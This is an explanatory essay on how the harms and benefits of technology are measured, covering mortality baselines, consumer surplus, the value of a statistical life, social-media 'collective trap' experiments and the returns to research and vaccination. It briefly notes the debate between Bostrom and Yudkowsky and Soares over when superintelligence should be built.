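# Do the Benefits of New Technology Outweigh Its Harms? The Historical Record, How It Is Measured, and What It Implies for AI Risk

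## What exactly is being claimed about technology's harms and benefits?

Vaccines, engines and artificial fertiliser have lengthened lives and made goods cheaper. Other inventions, and sometimes the same ones, have poisoned people, destroyed their trades or polluted the air. The historian Melvin Kranzberg (1917–1995) wrote that technology "is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral", which historians call his First Law. In Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr takes the law to mean that technology always has an effect, and that whether the effect is beneficial or harmful depends on other things, chiefly good institutions.

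People who defend technology often make two claims together. One is that technological change has done much more good than harm. The other is that its harms are small compared with the existing death, disease and poverty that technology could reduce. These claims compare different things, and either can be true while the other is false.

### Two comparisons

The claim that benefits exceed harms is about a technology's net welfare effect, which is all its gains to people minus all its losses, compared with what would have happened without it. That alternative is called the counterfactual, and it can be one in which the technology arrives later. Somebody else would probably have come up with most inventions eventually, so an inventor often deserves credit only for making the invention available sooner. The claim about relative size compares the same losses with the baseline harm, which is the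 death, disease and poverty that continue if nothing changes.

Suppose a fuel additive kills 200,000 people a year, saves nobody, and makes engines run a little more smoothly. About 60 million people die each year of all causes, so the additive's toll is small by comparison, at a third of one per cent. It may still do far more harm than good, because it prevents none of those deaths. Now suppose that medicine and sanitation in a rich country have already done most of what they can, and only 10,000 people a year die of anything a further invention might prevent. A transport network there kills 30,000 people a year and saves tens of millions of people an hour's travel every day. It kills three times as many people as further inventions might save, yet its benefits may exceed its harms, if hours can be weighed against lives at all (economists have methods for comparing the two).

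Simple algebra connects the two claims. Let *H* be the deaths a technology causes and *R* the baseline deaths. If the technology prevents a share *s* of the baseline deaths and brings no other benefit, it does more good than harm when *sR* > *H*, or *s* > *H*/*R*. If it causes deaths equal to one per cent of the baseline, it must prevent just over one per cent of baseline deaths to do more good than harm. For a given *H*, a larger baseline lowers the share the technology must prevent, but does not show that any particular technology prevents that share. *s* must include only deaths that would not have been prevented some other way.

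*H* is hard to add up because buyers and sellers do not bear all the losses. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the sale or use. Mokyr gives the example of nitrogen fertiliser. By 2000 the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen in the air, supplied half the nutrients in the world's crops, but the nitrates that farmers spread have caused algal blooms and dead zones in coastal waters. This can harm people who fish there, even if they never bought or sold fertiliser. A diffuse benefit is a small gain for each of very many people, such as slightly cheaper food for most shoppers. A concentrated harm is a large loss for each of relatively few people, such as the home weavers who, as the progress writer Crawford (2020) notes, could not compete with the power loom. Benefits can also be concentrated and harms diffuse. Mokyr points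 out that a polluter has no incentive to clean up, and that the costs are usually spread thinly across a large population.

### The deaths that happen anyway

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), a paper on when to build AI systems far more capable than people, puts the baseline at 170,000 deaths a day. United Nations estimates support this figure, with 62.39 million deaths in 2024, or 170,463 a day (Statistics Times, *World death and birth rate*, 2024). *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, since updated) gives 63 million for 2025. The Global Burden of Disease study, the other main source, estimates 60.0 million deaths for 2023, compared with the United Nations' 61.65 million. This gap of under three per cent is unsurprising because many countries do not register deaths fully, and researchers fill in the missing data from censuses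 and household surveys.

The mortality hazard is the chance that someone alive at the start of a year will die during it. With 63 million deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion, the world average is about 0.8 per cent, or roughly one in 130. Bostrom gives 0.05 to 0.08 per cent for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, a tenth of the world average or less.

Most of these deaths come from slow diseases. Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*, which draws on the Global Burden of Disease study, attributes 32 per cent of deaths in 2023 to heart diseases and 18 per cent to cancers. Non-communicable diseases as a whole, which also include chronic lung disease, account for about three-quarters. Infectious diseases cause about 14 per cent, maternal, neonatal and nutritional conditions about 3.6 per cent, and accidents a similar share to the latter. Suicide accounts for 1.3 per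 cent, and homicide and war together for less than 1 per cent.

The mix of deaths by age varies enormously by place. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* estimates that children under five account for 2.64 million of the 8.91 million deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, or about 30%, and about 3,100 of the 668,000 in the United Kingdom, or less than 0.5%. This matters for the claim about relative size because Our World in Data judges that vaccination, basic medicines, rehydration and newborn care, all of which already exist, could prevent a large share of child deaths. Anyone who counts these deaths as harm that a *new* technology could relieve has to explain why it would reach families that the existing ones have not.

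Ageing is different because nobody has a treatment for it yet, and it accounts for most of the baseline. Its exact share depends on which deaths are attributed to ageing. In notes from a World Economic Forum session, the philosopher Julian Savulescu gave the usual figure of 100,000 of the 150,000 deaths each day, without a breakdown (Savulescu 2009). The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey uses the same 100,000 in Big Think's *The Future of Immortality*, and defines it broadly as deaths from causes "that young adults rarely die of". Two-thirds of today's total would be about 113,000 deaths a day.

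Researchers who measure disease burden get smaller shares. They count disability-adjusted life years, which combine years of life lost to early death with years of healthy life lost to illness. Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*, used a clustering algorithm to group 304 diseases and injuries by the ages at which they do most damage. The group whose burden rises more or less steadily with age accounts for just over two-fifths of the global total. Chang, Skirbekk and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring population ageing*, instead tested whether new cases of each disease among adults rise quadratically with age. The 92 diseases that met this test accounted for 51.3 per cent of the burden among people aged 25 and over in 2017.

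All of this is consistent with the two-thirds figure, because ageing accounts for a smaller share of lost years of life than of deaths. A death at 85 takes away few years, while a death in infancy takes away seventy or more. Two-thirds is still a rough estimate, though the evidence that the share is rising is stronger. The United Nations expects more than half of all deaths in the late 2050s to occur at age 80 or older, up from 17 per cent in 1995.

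The baseline also limits how large the benefits can be. Technology can only postpone deaths, since people saved from heart disease later die of something else. Ashwin and colleagues calculate that completely eliminating ageing-related diseases, which they call unrealistic, would add 17.4 years to global life expectancy, and that eliminating the diseases of infancy would add 3.3 years.

### The car and the horse

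The baseline shows the scale of the problems technology might relieve, but it can't tell us whether any one invention was good overall. To judge that, Crawford compares the invention's overall effect, including both harms and benefits, with the alternatives. He adds that the best alternative at the time is typically what the invention replaced, as the car replaced the horse.

How beneficial a technology looks depends on the alternative it is compared with. Horses left dung in the streets, bolted, kicked, and ate the produce of a good deal of farmland, so an early car looks like a plain improvement on them for anyone who could afford one. But it has an advantage over electric trams and bicycles only on journeys that they served badly. Lead in petrol cured engine knock but later turned out to be highly toxic, so leaded petrol should be compared with other cures for knock.

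The account's end date matters as much. An account of the internal combustion engine that ends in 1920 leaves out all of the leaded petrol and nearly all of the warming. Mokyr, in his Bocconi University essay, recalls that *The Economist* asked more than twenty-five years ago whether anyone would have adopted the engine if it had borne its full environmental cost from the start. A later end date can also make a technology look better, because people learn to manage it. Crawford's example is nineteenth-century cities, which were deadlier than the countryside until better water and sewage systems arrived around the end of the century. An assessment of city life made in 1850 would have been much harsher than one made in 1950.

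The balance of benefits and harms also depends on whom we count. Cars give drivers speed and range, but farriers lose their trade, pedestrians die in collisions, children living beside main roads breathe exhaust, and people not yet born will live with the carbon dioxide. Car sales don't settle whether the benefits outweigh the harms because, as Crawford warns, an industrial shift sometimes removes the old option. If a city has torn up its tram lines, buying a car shows that someone prefers driving to walking, but not that they prefer it to taking the tram.

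A sensible person could consistently believe that the car was a great improvement on the horse for farmers in 1930, but be unsure whether it was an improvement on a good tram network for city dwellers by 2000, once future generations are counted. Most disputes about whether a technology "was worth it" are partly disputes about what to compare it with, whom to count and what date to judge it at, so stating these choices first saves time.

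### What "systematically" could mean

The claim that technology's benefits exceed its harms usually covers far more than one invention. In *Technological progress isn't always good* (2026), the journalist Matthew Yglesias describes the popular version, in which new technology brings fear and disruption and then always turns out for the best. The claim that benefits *systematically* exceed harms could mean any of three things, and different evidence would refute each.

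The most modest version of the claim is that the benefits of all technologies together exceed their harms. Crawford holds something like this when he writes that technology and industry have, on the whole and over the long run, improved life along almost every dimension. This claim can be true even if many inventions were harmful. To refute it, one would have to show that people as a whole are worse off than they would have been without the inventions, externalities included. Mokyr gives a reason to trust the usual accounts less, because they treat costly inputs such as clean air as free and so, in his view, overstate historical productivity growth wherever the damage was large. But this would refute the claim only if the omitted harms were as large as the entire gain. A single technology could do that much harm by causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally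 permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

A stronger meaning is that nearly every technology, taken by itself, does more good than harm. Asbestos, leaded petrol and the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer are possible exceptions, but a handful of exceptions is consistent with "nearly every" if there are thousands of inventions. A list of inventions compiled without knowing how they turned out would refute the claim if a sizeable share of them had done net harm. Such a list is hard to compile because it needs a rule for what counts as one technology. Leaded petrol looks like a failure on its own, but if it is counted as part of the motor car, its harm is only one part of a larger total. This claim also doesn't settle whether the total benefits of all technologies exceed their total harms. A thousand small successes and one ruinous failure would satisfy it and leave the total negative,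 while a few inventions on the scale of vaccination could make the total positive even if most others did harm.

The third meaning is a forecast that the regularity will hold for technologies nobody has built yet. Policy arguments depend on this forecast, and it is the hardest meaning to support. Only a future technology that does net harm could refute it, and that evidence would come too late to be useful. Beforehand, we can examine why the record has been good and whether the same causes will operate again. Yglesias thinks the optimists are right in the vast majority of cases, but only because those cases come from the past 250 years and from disputes within particular political communities. He finds exceptions further back. Farming fed more people, but it also equipped settled societies to kill or enslave the hunter-gatherers on good land, and ships that could cross the Atlantic led to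 the destruction of the Inca world. The Inca case refutes the idea that everyone gains in the end. Whether it also counts against the claim that total benefits exceed total harms depends on how Inca losses compare with gains elsewhere, which again raises the question of whom to count.

Mokyr attributes technology's good record to people noticing unintended damage and repairing it, which he thinks has worked more often than not. He also says that regulators or courts have to compel the repair, and that this is harder when the damage is planetary because many states have to act together. If he is right, the reliability of the forecast depends on the institutions that will handle the next technology.

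### Who makes the claims, and for what

Writers on progress such as Crawford compare benefits and harms to argue that a critic of a technology owes the public a viable alternative. Mokyr, an economist of innovation, concludes in the Bocconi University essay that the world needs more technology and the institutions to govern it. Advocates of research on ageing, such as de Grey and Savulescu, use the size of the baseline to argue that the research is urgent.

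Bostrom carries that urgency over to AI, arguing that people now alive would live longer in expectation if someone developed superintelligence reasonably soon, even at a high risk of disaster. He allows for a brief pause before full deployment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* he cites, want a global ban on advanced AI because they regard catastrophe as almost certain. They don't need to dispute any figure for the baseline, because the death of everyone alive would equal about 130 years of deaths at the present rate.

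## How can a lost life and a cheaper product be put on one scale?

Calculating a technology's net effect on welfare requires measuring an hour saved, a cheaper shirt and a death in the same unit. Economists usually choose money, because people already exchange it for most other things, including small changes in their own chance of dying. Researchers can infer from these choices how much of one thing people would give up for another. This method treats people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, which is sometimes a bad assumption.

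### What buyers gain when a price falls

Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid for a product minus what they did pay. Someone who would have paid $50 for a lamp and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $30. For a whole market, economists draw a demand curve, which plots how many units people would buy at each price. The curve's height is the most that the next buyer would pay, so the total surplus is the area below the curve and above the price. *How much is social media worth* (2018) cites an estimate that eBay's users gained a median of $4 per transaction in 2003, or $7 billion in total.

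The demand curve is hard to find because researchers see only the prices that sellers charged. A very large fall in price helps because it shows how sales respond over a wide range of prices. Leunig and Voth (2011), in *Spinning Welfare*, used two such falls. One followed Henry Ford's moving assembly line. The average inflation-adjusted price of a car sold in the United States fell from $2,126 in 1908 to $317 in 1923, and yearly sales rose from 64,000 to 3.6 million. The other followed the mechanisation of cotton spinning in Britain.

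Their simplest measure, the social saving, is the extra cost of making the final quantity by the old method. It equals (*P₀* − *P₁*) × *Q₁*, where *P₀* and *P₁* are the old and new prices and *Q₁* is the final quantity. For cars this comes to $6.6 billion in 1908 dollars, or 14.7 per cent of American GDP in 1923, when car sales made up only 2.6 per cent. This is an upper bound, because it counts a gain of $1,809 for every buyer in 1923, though hardly anyone had bought a car at the 1908 price.

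A better estimate also uses the starting quantity, *Q₀*. Joining the 1908 and 1923 points with a straight line gives a surplus of (*P₀* − *P₁*) × (*Q₀* + *Q₁*)/2, which is 7.5 per cent of GDP. Leunig and Voth also had prices and sales for the years in between, which show that most buyers entered the market only once cars were fairly cheap. The area under the curve through those points is 1.8 per cent of GDP, an eighth of the social saving. Two other ways of estimating the surplus gave 1.2 and 3.5 per cent. For the cotton that British consumers bought, the social saving is 7.5 per cent of GDP, the straight-line estimate is 4.5 per cent and the fitted-curve estimate is 2.6 per cent.

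The gap between surplus and social saving depends on two numbers. One is *r*, the old price divided by the new. The other is *e*, the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by one per cent (so it is normally negative). If the elasticity is constant,

surplus ÷ social saving = (*r*^(*e*+1) − 1) ÷ ((*e* + 1)(*r* − 1)).

For cars, *r* was 6.7 and *e* was −1.67, which gives 0.19 and a surplus of 2.8 per cent of GDP. For cotton, *r* was 8.5 and *e* was −0.94, which gives 0.30. Leunig and Voth compare the price cut to a bribe. If people need a large bribe before they will buy something, it wasn't worth its old price to them, so they gain less from the cut.

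These calculations assume that only the price changed how many cars people wanted. Leunig and Voth correct for economic growth, which barely changes the figure for cars and raises the figure for cotton by about a tenth. They don't correct for better roads, which would have led people to buy more cars at any price.

### What GDP misses

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, so it includes what buyers spent but not the extra they would have been willing to spend. This omission can be large. Between 1784 and 1820, the weight of cotton Britain processed rose from 11 million pounds to 120 million. But processing each pound became so much cheaper that the total value of the work rose only from about £5 million to £6.3 million, at 1784 prices, and fell as a share of GDP. Statisticians recover part of such a gain when they adjust GDP for falling prices,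 but they can't do this for a new product, which has no earlier price, and can't easily do it for a free one.

*Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) values free services by how much people would have to be paid to go without them. Participants choose between keeping a service, such as Facebook, and giving it up for a set period for a sum of money. They get the money only if they give the service up, so they have a reason to answer honestly. Offering different sums to many people shows what share would refuse $10, $50 or $100, and those shares give a demand curve. The experiments found large gains from digital goods that GDP and productivity figures miss. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni proposed repeating the exercise regularly for a representative sample of goods, as a cheap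 supplement to the national accounts.

People often name a larger sum when asked what they would accept to give something up than when asked what they would pay to keep it, partly because their budget limits only what they can pay. A student with $20 to spare can't pay $50 to keep an app but can refuse $50 to give it up.

### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the sum a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Economists derive it mainly from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike, except that one has one more death per 10,000 workers each year and pays $1,000 a year more. Each year, 10,000 workers in the riskier job together receive an extra $10 million, and one extra death is expected among them, so the VSL is $10 million. Each worker has put a price on a one-in-10,000 risk of death rather than on their own life.

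Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers compare large numbers of workers and use statistics to separate the effect of fatal risk from the effects of education, experience, region and the risk of nonfatal injury. Purchases can provide a second estimate. If a $60 alarm cuts the buyer's chance of dying by one in 100,000, people who buy it for that reason have a VSL of at least $6 million, and well-informed people who don't buy it have a lower one.

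Both methods assume that people know the risks. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk Within Reason*, give reasons to doubt this. A typical worker at the time had a 3 per cent chance each year of an injury that made them miss a day's work, so people could learn something about that risk by watching their colleagues. Deaths are much rarer, so their risk is harder to learn this way. People also find it very hard to tell a risk of one in 10 million from one in 100,000, though the second is a hundred times as large.

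People can be inconsistent in what they will pay to reduce a risk, even when the odds are plain. Zeckhauser and Viscusi describe a forced game of Russian roulette in which the player can buy back one bullet. With three bullets in six chambers, the purchase cuts the chance of death from three in six to two in six. With one bullet, it cuts the chance from one in six to zero. The reduction is the same in both cases. A player should pay at least as much in the first, since money is of less use to someone who may still be shot. In experiments, people typically offer more in the second, because they like certainty. Dividing each offer by the reduction in risk would give two different values for the same life.

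A VSL estimated from wages is probably too low when analysts apply it to imposed dangers, such as pollution from a nearby factory. People who take dangerous jobs may mind danger less than others do, or may have had no better offer. Zeckhauser and Viscusi add that people tolerate a risk they have chosen more readily than one they can't control.

Income raises a harder problem, because poor people have less money to spend on safety. If VSL rises in proportion to income, a country with a tenth of the income has a VSL of $1 million where a rich one has $10 million, and a factory whose products are worth $200 million a year to buyers could kill 100 people a year there and still pass a cost-benefit test. Defenders of the lower figure say that it reflects what people would choose for themselves, and that forcing them to buy safety at rich-country prices would leave them less for food and schooling.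 This is a good argument when the people at risk would also pay for the safety, but a bad one when the buyers live abroad, because then the victims' poverty just makes them cheaper to harm. Within one country, governments usually avoid the issue by using a single average figure for everyone.

A single figure also gives a death at 90 the same weight as a death at 9. Willingness to pay doesn't clearly support any other rule, since an old person has fewer years to protect but may have more savings and fewer other things to spend them on.

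### Counting years instead of deaths

Health researchers usually count years of life. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life weighted by how healthy it is, with full health weighted 1 and death 0. To find the weights in between, researchers can ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with, say, severe arthritis. If the typical answer is seven, a year with severe arthritis counts as 0.7, and a drug that gives someone five more such years provides 3.5 QALYs.

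The disability-adjusted life year (DALY), the unit of disease burden, instead measures years lost to early death and illness, with each year of illness weighted by its severity. The Global Burden of Disease study measures years lost to early death against one standard life expectancy for the whole world, so a death at 30 counts the same in Malawi as in Japan. An analyst who calculates QALYs from local life expectancy will find that preventing that death saves fewer years in Malawi than in Japan.

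Neither unit depends on income, which removes VSL's bias against the poor, but both give much less weight to the deaths of old people. Defenders say this is fair because an 85-year-old has already had the years that a child would lose. Critics reply that the same arithmetic counts against disabled people, because 20 more years of life for someone whose health has a weight of 0.7 yields 14 QALYs, compared with 20 for someone in full health.

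Analysts can use QALYs to rank two medicines, but they can't compare a medicine with cheaper cloth until they put a price on a QALY. They often get that price by dividing a VSL by the years of life saved by preventing one death, so any error in the VSL carries over into the price.

### A worked example

Suppose a technology has 5 million users, each of whom gains $300 of consumer surplus a year, and causes 100 extra deaths a year. The users gain $1.5 billion a year, or $15 million for each death. Their gains outweigh the deaths at a VSL of $10 million but not at any VSL above $15 million. The table shows how the result changes if the analyst counts life years or if the deaths come later. The $250,000 value of a life year is a VSL of $10 million divided by 40 remaining years.

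| Assumption | Yearly loss | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|
| VSL of $10 million | $1.00 billion | +$0.50 billion |
| VSL of $20 million | $2.00 billion | −$0.50 billion |
| $250,000 a life year, 40 years lost per death | $1.00 billion | +$0.50 billion |
| $250,000 a life year, 10 years lost per death | $0.25 billion | +$1.25 billion |
| $250,000 a life year, 75 years lost per death | $1.88 billion | −$0.38 billion |
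| VSL of $20 million, deaths 30 years later, discounted at 3 per cent a year | $0.82 billion | +$0.68 billion |

The technology passes comfortably if it kills people in their late seventies and fails if it kills the same number of small children. It also matters whether the people at risk accepted it. If the 100 victims are users, each user runs a yearly risk of one in 50,000, which at a VSL of $10 million is worth $200 to avoid. A user who understood the risk would still accept it for a gain of $300. If the victims are bystanders, the total is the same, but they never agreed to the risk.

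The last row uses discounting, which means counting a future gain or loss as less than a present one. At 3 per cent a year, a dollar invested today grows to $2.43 in 30 years, so 41 cents today can pay for a dollar of harm then. At that rate, a technology whose victims fall ill 30 years after exposure would fail only at a VSL above $36 million. The choice of rate matters more than most other choices in the calculation, as the threshold is $20 million at 1 per cent and $114 million at 7 per cent.

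The argument from investment is sound for money but much weaker for deaths. Nobody suffers less from dying in 2056 than in 2026, and the 41 cents protects future victims only if someone sets it aside. Analysts can partly correct for this by letting VSL grow with income. If both grow by 2 per cent a year, a death in 30 years counts for about 75 per cent of a death today instead of 41 per cent. Over centuries, even modest rates lead to strange results. At 3 per cent, one death now outweighs 7,000 deaths in 300 years. Zeckhauser and Viscusi suggest imagining what we would decide if our great-grandchildren could pay us to preserve resources and the environment. This is a useful corrective, though we have to guess what they would offer.

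### Does choosing a product show that it helps the chooser?

Everything so far assumes that people who choose a product are better off with it. Familiar exceptions include buyers who don't know that a product is poisonous and buyers who are addicted to it. Bursztyn and three co-authors tested a less obvious exception, in which a well-informed person with perfect self-control chooses a product but still wishes it didn't exist.

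This can happen if other people's use makes life worse for those who abstain. Let *u*(1, *X*) be the value of using a free product when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) the value of abstaining. The standard consumer surplus is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*). Whether the product's existence is good for its user depends instead on how *u*(1, *X*) compares with *u*(0, 0), the value of life when nobody has it, which can be set at zero. Suppose using an app is worth −$20 to someone, and being the only one without it is worth −$70. The standard surplus is $50, but the app has made the user $20 worse off than if nobody had it.

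*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measured both quantities among American college students in 2023. The main analysis covered 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Students first stated the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate the app for four weeks while everyone else kept it. A computer would then draw a random offer, and students whose minimum was below it could be selected to deactivate and receive the full offer. Overstating the minimum could therefore only make them miss an offer they would have accepted. Students next stated the payment they would need if all the other participating students at their university had also received an offer to deactivate. Finally, they chose between everyone keeping the app and all participants, themselves included, losing it, with money attached to one option or the other. A minus sign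 in the table means users would pay.

| Average payment that users needed | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| To leave when other participants had also received an offer | $39 | $37 |
| For all participants to leave, themselves included | −$24 | −$6 |

When no money was involved, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users preferred that everyone leave. Students who didn't use the apps would pay even more to have others leave, $65 on average for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. (The sometimes-quoted figures of $59 and $28 for TikTok users come from a 2023 draft.) When asked why they still used the app, users who would prefer a world without it most often cited fear of missing out (76 per cent of these Instagram users and 40 per cent of these TikTok users). A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction, so self-control was part of the problem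 too.

The evidence has limits. The mass deactivation never took place, because the researchers didn't recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university. Participants in the Instagram experiment had, on average, put the chance of it happening at 45 per cent. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. A simpler question also gave a milder result for TikTok, with only 33 per cent of its users saying they would rather live in a world without it, compared with 57 per cent for Instagram. The experiment is good evidence that many users are caught in this way, but weaker evidence that the average user is.

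An economist who trusts consumers' choices can reply that such cases depend on network effects, which make a product more worth having as more people use it, and that most products aren't like this. The reply is largely right. People don't generally buy antibiotics or washing machines for fear of being the only person without one. When Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on map apps, which people can give up with little social consequence, users still placed a positive value on the apps' existence. However, network effects alone aren't enough to trap people. A telephone becomes more useful as others get one, but this traps nobody unless people without telephones become worse off than before.

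Luxury brands are another exception. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, 44 per cent of those who owned a luxury brand said they would prefer a world without it. Cars can work in a similar way, even when buyers don't care about status. If a city tears up its tram lines, residents who preferred the trams have to buy cars, and their purchases count towards consumer surplus.

Network effects also make it harder to measure what people would lose if a service closed. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared a proposed American ban on TikTok with a single user's deactivation. People valued other social apps substantially more under the ban, when everyone would leave TikTok together. Studies that pay individuals to leave one at a time therefore tend to overstate what people would lose if everyone left at once.

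### What the sums leave out

Some losses have no reliable price under any of these methods. When the power loom displaced home weavers, they lost wages, which economists can estimate, and a trade around which they had organised their households. Because they were poor, they would have paid little to keep that trade, but they might have demanded more to give it up than any mill owner could afford. Choosing which amount to use as the measure of their loss means deciding whether they had a right to their way of life, which economists cannot settle with a demand curve.

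Technologies also change what people want. Someone who grew up with a smartphone may demand a large payment to give it up for a month, though people in 1980 didn't feel deprived without one. The payment partly reflects habits and social arrangements that the phone created. An economist must value the phone using either the preferences people had before it or the ones they have now, and neither is neutral.

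Animals buy nothing, so their interests count only as far as people are willing to pay to protect them. If closer confinement makes chicken cheaper, the saving to shoppers counts as consumer surplus, but the birds' suffering is left out of the total unless someone would pay to relieve it. Analysts could give that suffering a direct weight, but they would have to choose the weight on moral grounds.

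The methods work worst for tail risks, low-probability events so damaging that they can dominate an average. VSL is estimated from small risks faced by people who expect to be alive to spend the money. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 chance of death would not accept $10 million for certain death, so the figure can't simply be scaled up. Multiplying $10 million by the world's 8.2 billion people gives $82,000 trillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year, and nobody could pay or receive it.

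The probability of a harm is often at least as hard to estimate as its price. Zeckhauser and Viscusi distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't, and from ignorance, where people can't list what might happen. They point out that when a yearly risk is about one in 10 million, learning whether an estimate is wrong by a factor of ten would take years of widespread observation. Such observation isn't possible for a disaster that can happen only once.

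## How large have the benefits of past technologies been?

The broadest estimate covers the whole American economy. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, compared the value of economic growth with the cost of the research behind it and found that a dollar of research yields an average of about $13 in benefits.

### Thirteen dollars for one

Let *y* be income per person, *x* research spending per person, *g* the rate at which both grow each year, and *r* the discount rate, which must be higher than *g*. The present value of all future income is then *y*/(*r* − *g*). Jones and Summers assume that if research stopped for good, productivity would stop rising and income would stay where it is, with a present value of *y*/*r*. The benefit of research is the difference between the two, *gy*/(*r*(*r* − *g*)). Its cost is the present value of all future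 research spending, *x*/(*r* − *g*). Dividing one by the other gives

benefits ÷ costs = (*g*/*r*) ÷ (*x*/*y*).

Stopping research for one year gives the same ratio and is easier to picture. The economy would save that year's research spending, *x*/*y* of its income, but reach every later level of income a year late. Its income would be a share *g* lower in each future year, a loss with a present value of *g*/*r*.

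American income per person has grown by about 1.8 per cent a year, and research and development takes about 2.7 per cent of GDP. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the ratio of benefits to costs is (0.018/0.05)/0.027, or 13.3. The ratio rises to 33.3 at a discount rate of 2 per cent and falls to 6.7 at 10 per cent. Benefits would only equal costs at a discount rate of 67 per cent.

This method has two advantages over adding up the gains from famous inventions. Total research spending includes the projects that failed. And sales that an innovator takes from a rival don't raise GDP, because the rival's loss offsets them. But the basic version attributes all growth to formal research and assumes that the benefits of research arrive immediately.

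Jones and Summers relax both assumptions. If the gains arrive *D* years late, the ratio is multiplied by e^(−(*r* − *g*)*D*). They set *r* − *g* at 5 per cent here, although their main figures, 5 per cent for *r* and 1.8 per cent for *g*, imply 3.2 per cent. A 20-year delay leaves a ratio of 4.9 with their value and 7.0 with the lower one. Capital investment matters more than delay. A better microprocessor is useless until somebody builds factories to make it and buys machines that contain it, so some or all of that investment belongs with the costs. By contrast, counting the value of living longer, most of which GDP leaves out, would raise the ratio. The table applies each change separately to the basic ratio.

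| Change to the basic calculation | Benefit per $1 |
|---|---|
| None | $13.30 |
| Gains arrive after 10 years | $8.10 |
| Gains arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| A third of growth credited to capital instead of research | $8.90 |
| Net private investment added to costs | $5.30 |
| All investment that raises capital per worker added to costs | $4.00 |
| Longer life added to benefits, low estimate | $15.80 |
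| Longer life added to benefits, high estimate | $31.90 |

The health figures are the most speculative. They are based on the assumption that being alive is a kind of consumption. This makes up a quarter of total consumption in the low estimate and half in the high one, and grows by 1 or 2.5 per cent a year. Some growth may also come from ideas that cost nothing, as when workers find a quicker way to do a job. If half of growth came from such ideas, the $4 estimate would fall to $2. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative figure, and think that reasonable allowances for health or for overstated inflation could raise it to $10 or $20.

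None of these versions subtracts the harms that GDP leaves out. GDP falls if pollution ruins a harvest, but not if pollution shortens a retired person's life. Jones and Summers do not deduct anything for dirty air, future climate damage, the distress of people whose trades disappear, or the suffering of animals. Their health adjustment does capture some deaths indirectly, since life expectancy would have risen further if cars and smoke had killed nobody.

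If each dollar spent on research returns $4 in benefits, uncounted harms would have to cancel three-quarters of measured growth before research stopped being worth its cost. After 50 years of growth at 1.8 per cent, those harms would have to equal about 45 per cent of GDP every year. Harms that large would be hard to show for technology in general, but a particular product could still do more harm than good.

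### Who receives the gains

Inventors receive very little of this benefit. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, studied American firms' profits from their own innovations and estimated that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the social value they create. Most of the value goes to buyers, because rivals copy good ideas and competition drives prices down.

The 2 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the 13.3 figure. If both were right for company research, a firm that spent a dollar would create $13.30 of value, keep only 27 cents and soon give up research. Yet private returns to research are 20 to 30 per cent a year, according to a review that Jones and Summers cite. The two figures probably describe different things, because governments pay for some research without seeking a profit, and part of productivity growth comes from outside research. The 2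 per cent is better read as a sign that the share is very small than as a precise estimate.

If innovators capture even roughly 2 per cent of the value of their inventions, profit is a poor measure of what an invention is worth to everyone else. The figure does not show how the other 98 per cent is divided between rich and poor buyers, or what happened to the workers whom the innovation displaced.

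### Longer lives

Monetary measures leave out much of what people gained from technology, because many of them would have died in infancy without it. Jones and Summers give American life expectancy as 47.3 years in 1900, 69.7 in 1960 and 78.5 in 2018, so more than 70 per cent of the gain came before 1960. Infant deaths fell from 100 per 1,000 births in 1915 to 5.6 in 2017. In 1900, 18 per cent of American boys died before their first birthday. By 2005, according to the economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel, cumulative mortality among males did not reach 18 per cent until age 62.

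Vaccination has the most detailed estimate of lives saved of any technology. In 1974 the World Health Organization (WHO) launched a programme to bring childhood vaccines to every country. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that vaccines against 14 diseases prevented 154 million deaths over the next 50 years, 146 million of them among children under five. That is about 3 million a year, compared with some 60 million deaths a year from all causes today. The measles vaccine accounts for 93.7 million of the deaths prevented. Each death prevented gained an average of 66 years of full health, because nearly all the people saved were young children.

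The researchers modelled a world in which incomes, nutrition and medical care improved as they did in reality, but nobody received these vaccines. For measles and polio, they simulated how infection would have spread through each of 194 countries, to account for the protection that vaccinated people give to others. For tetanus, diphtheria, whooping cough and tuberculosis, they worked backwards from recorded deaths. In the simplest case, if vaccination protects 80 per cent of children and a disease still kills 100, it would have killed about 500 without the vaccine, so the vaccine saved about 400. For most of the other diseases, existing models covered about 110 countries since 2000, and the researchers extended them to the remaining countries and years.

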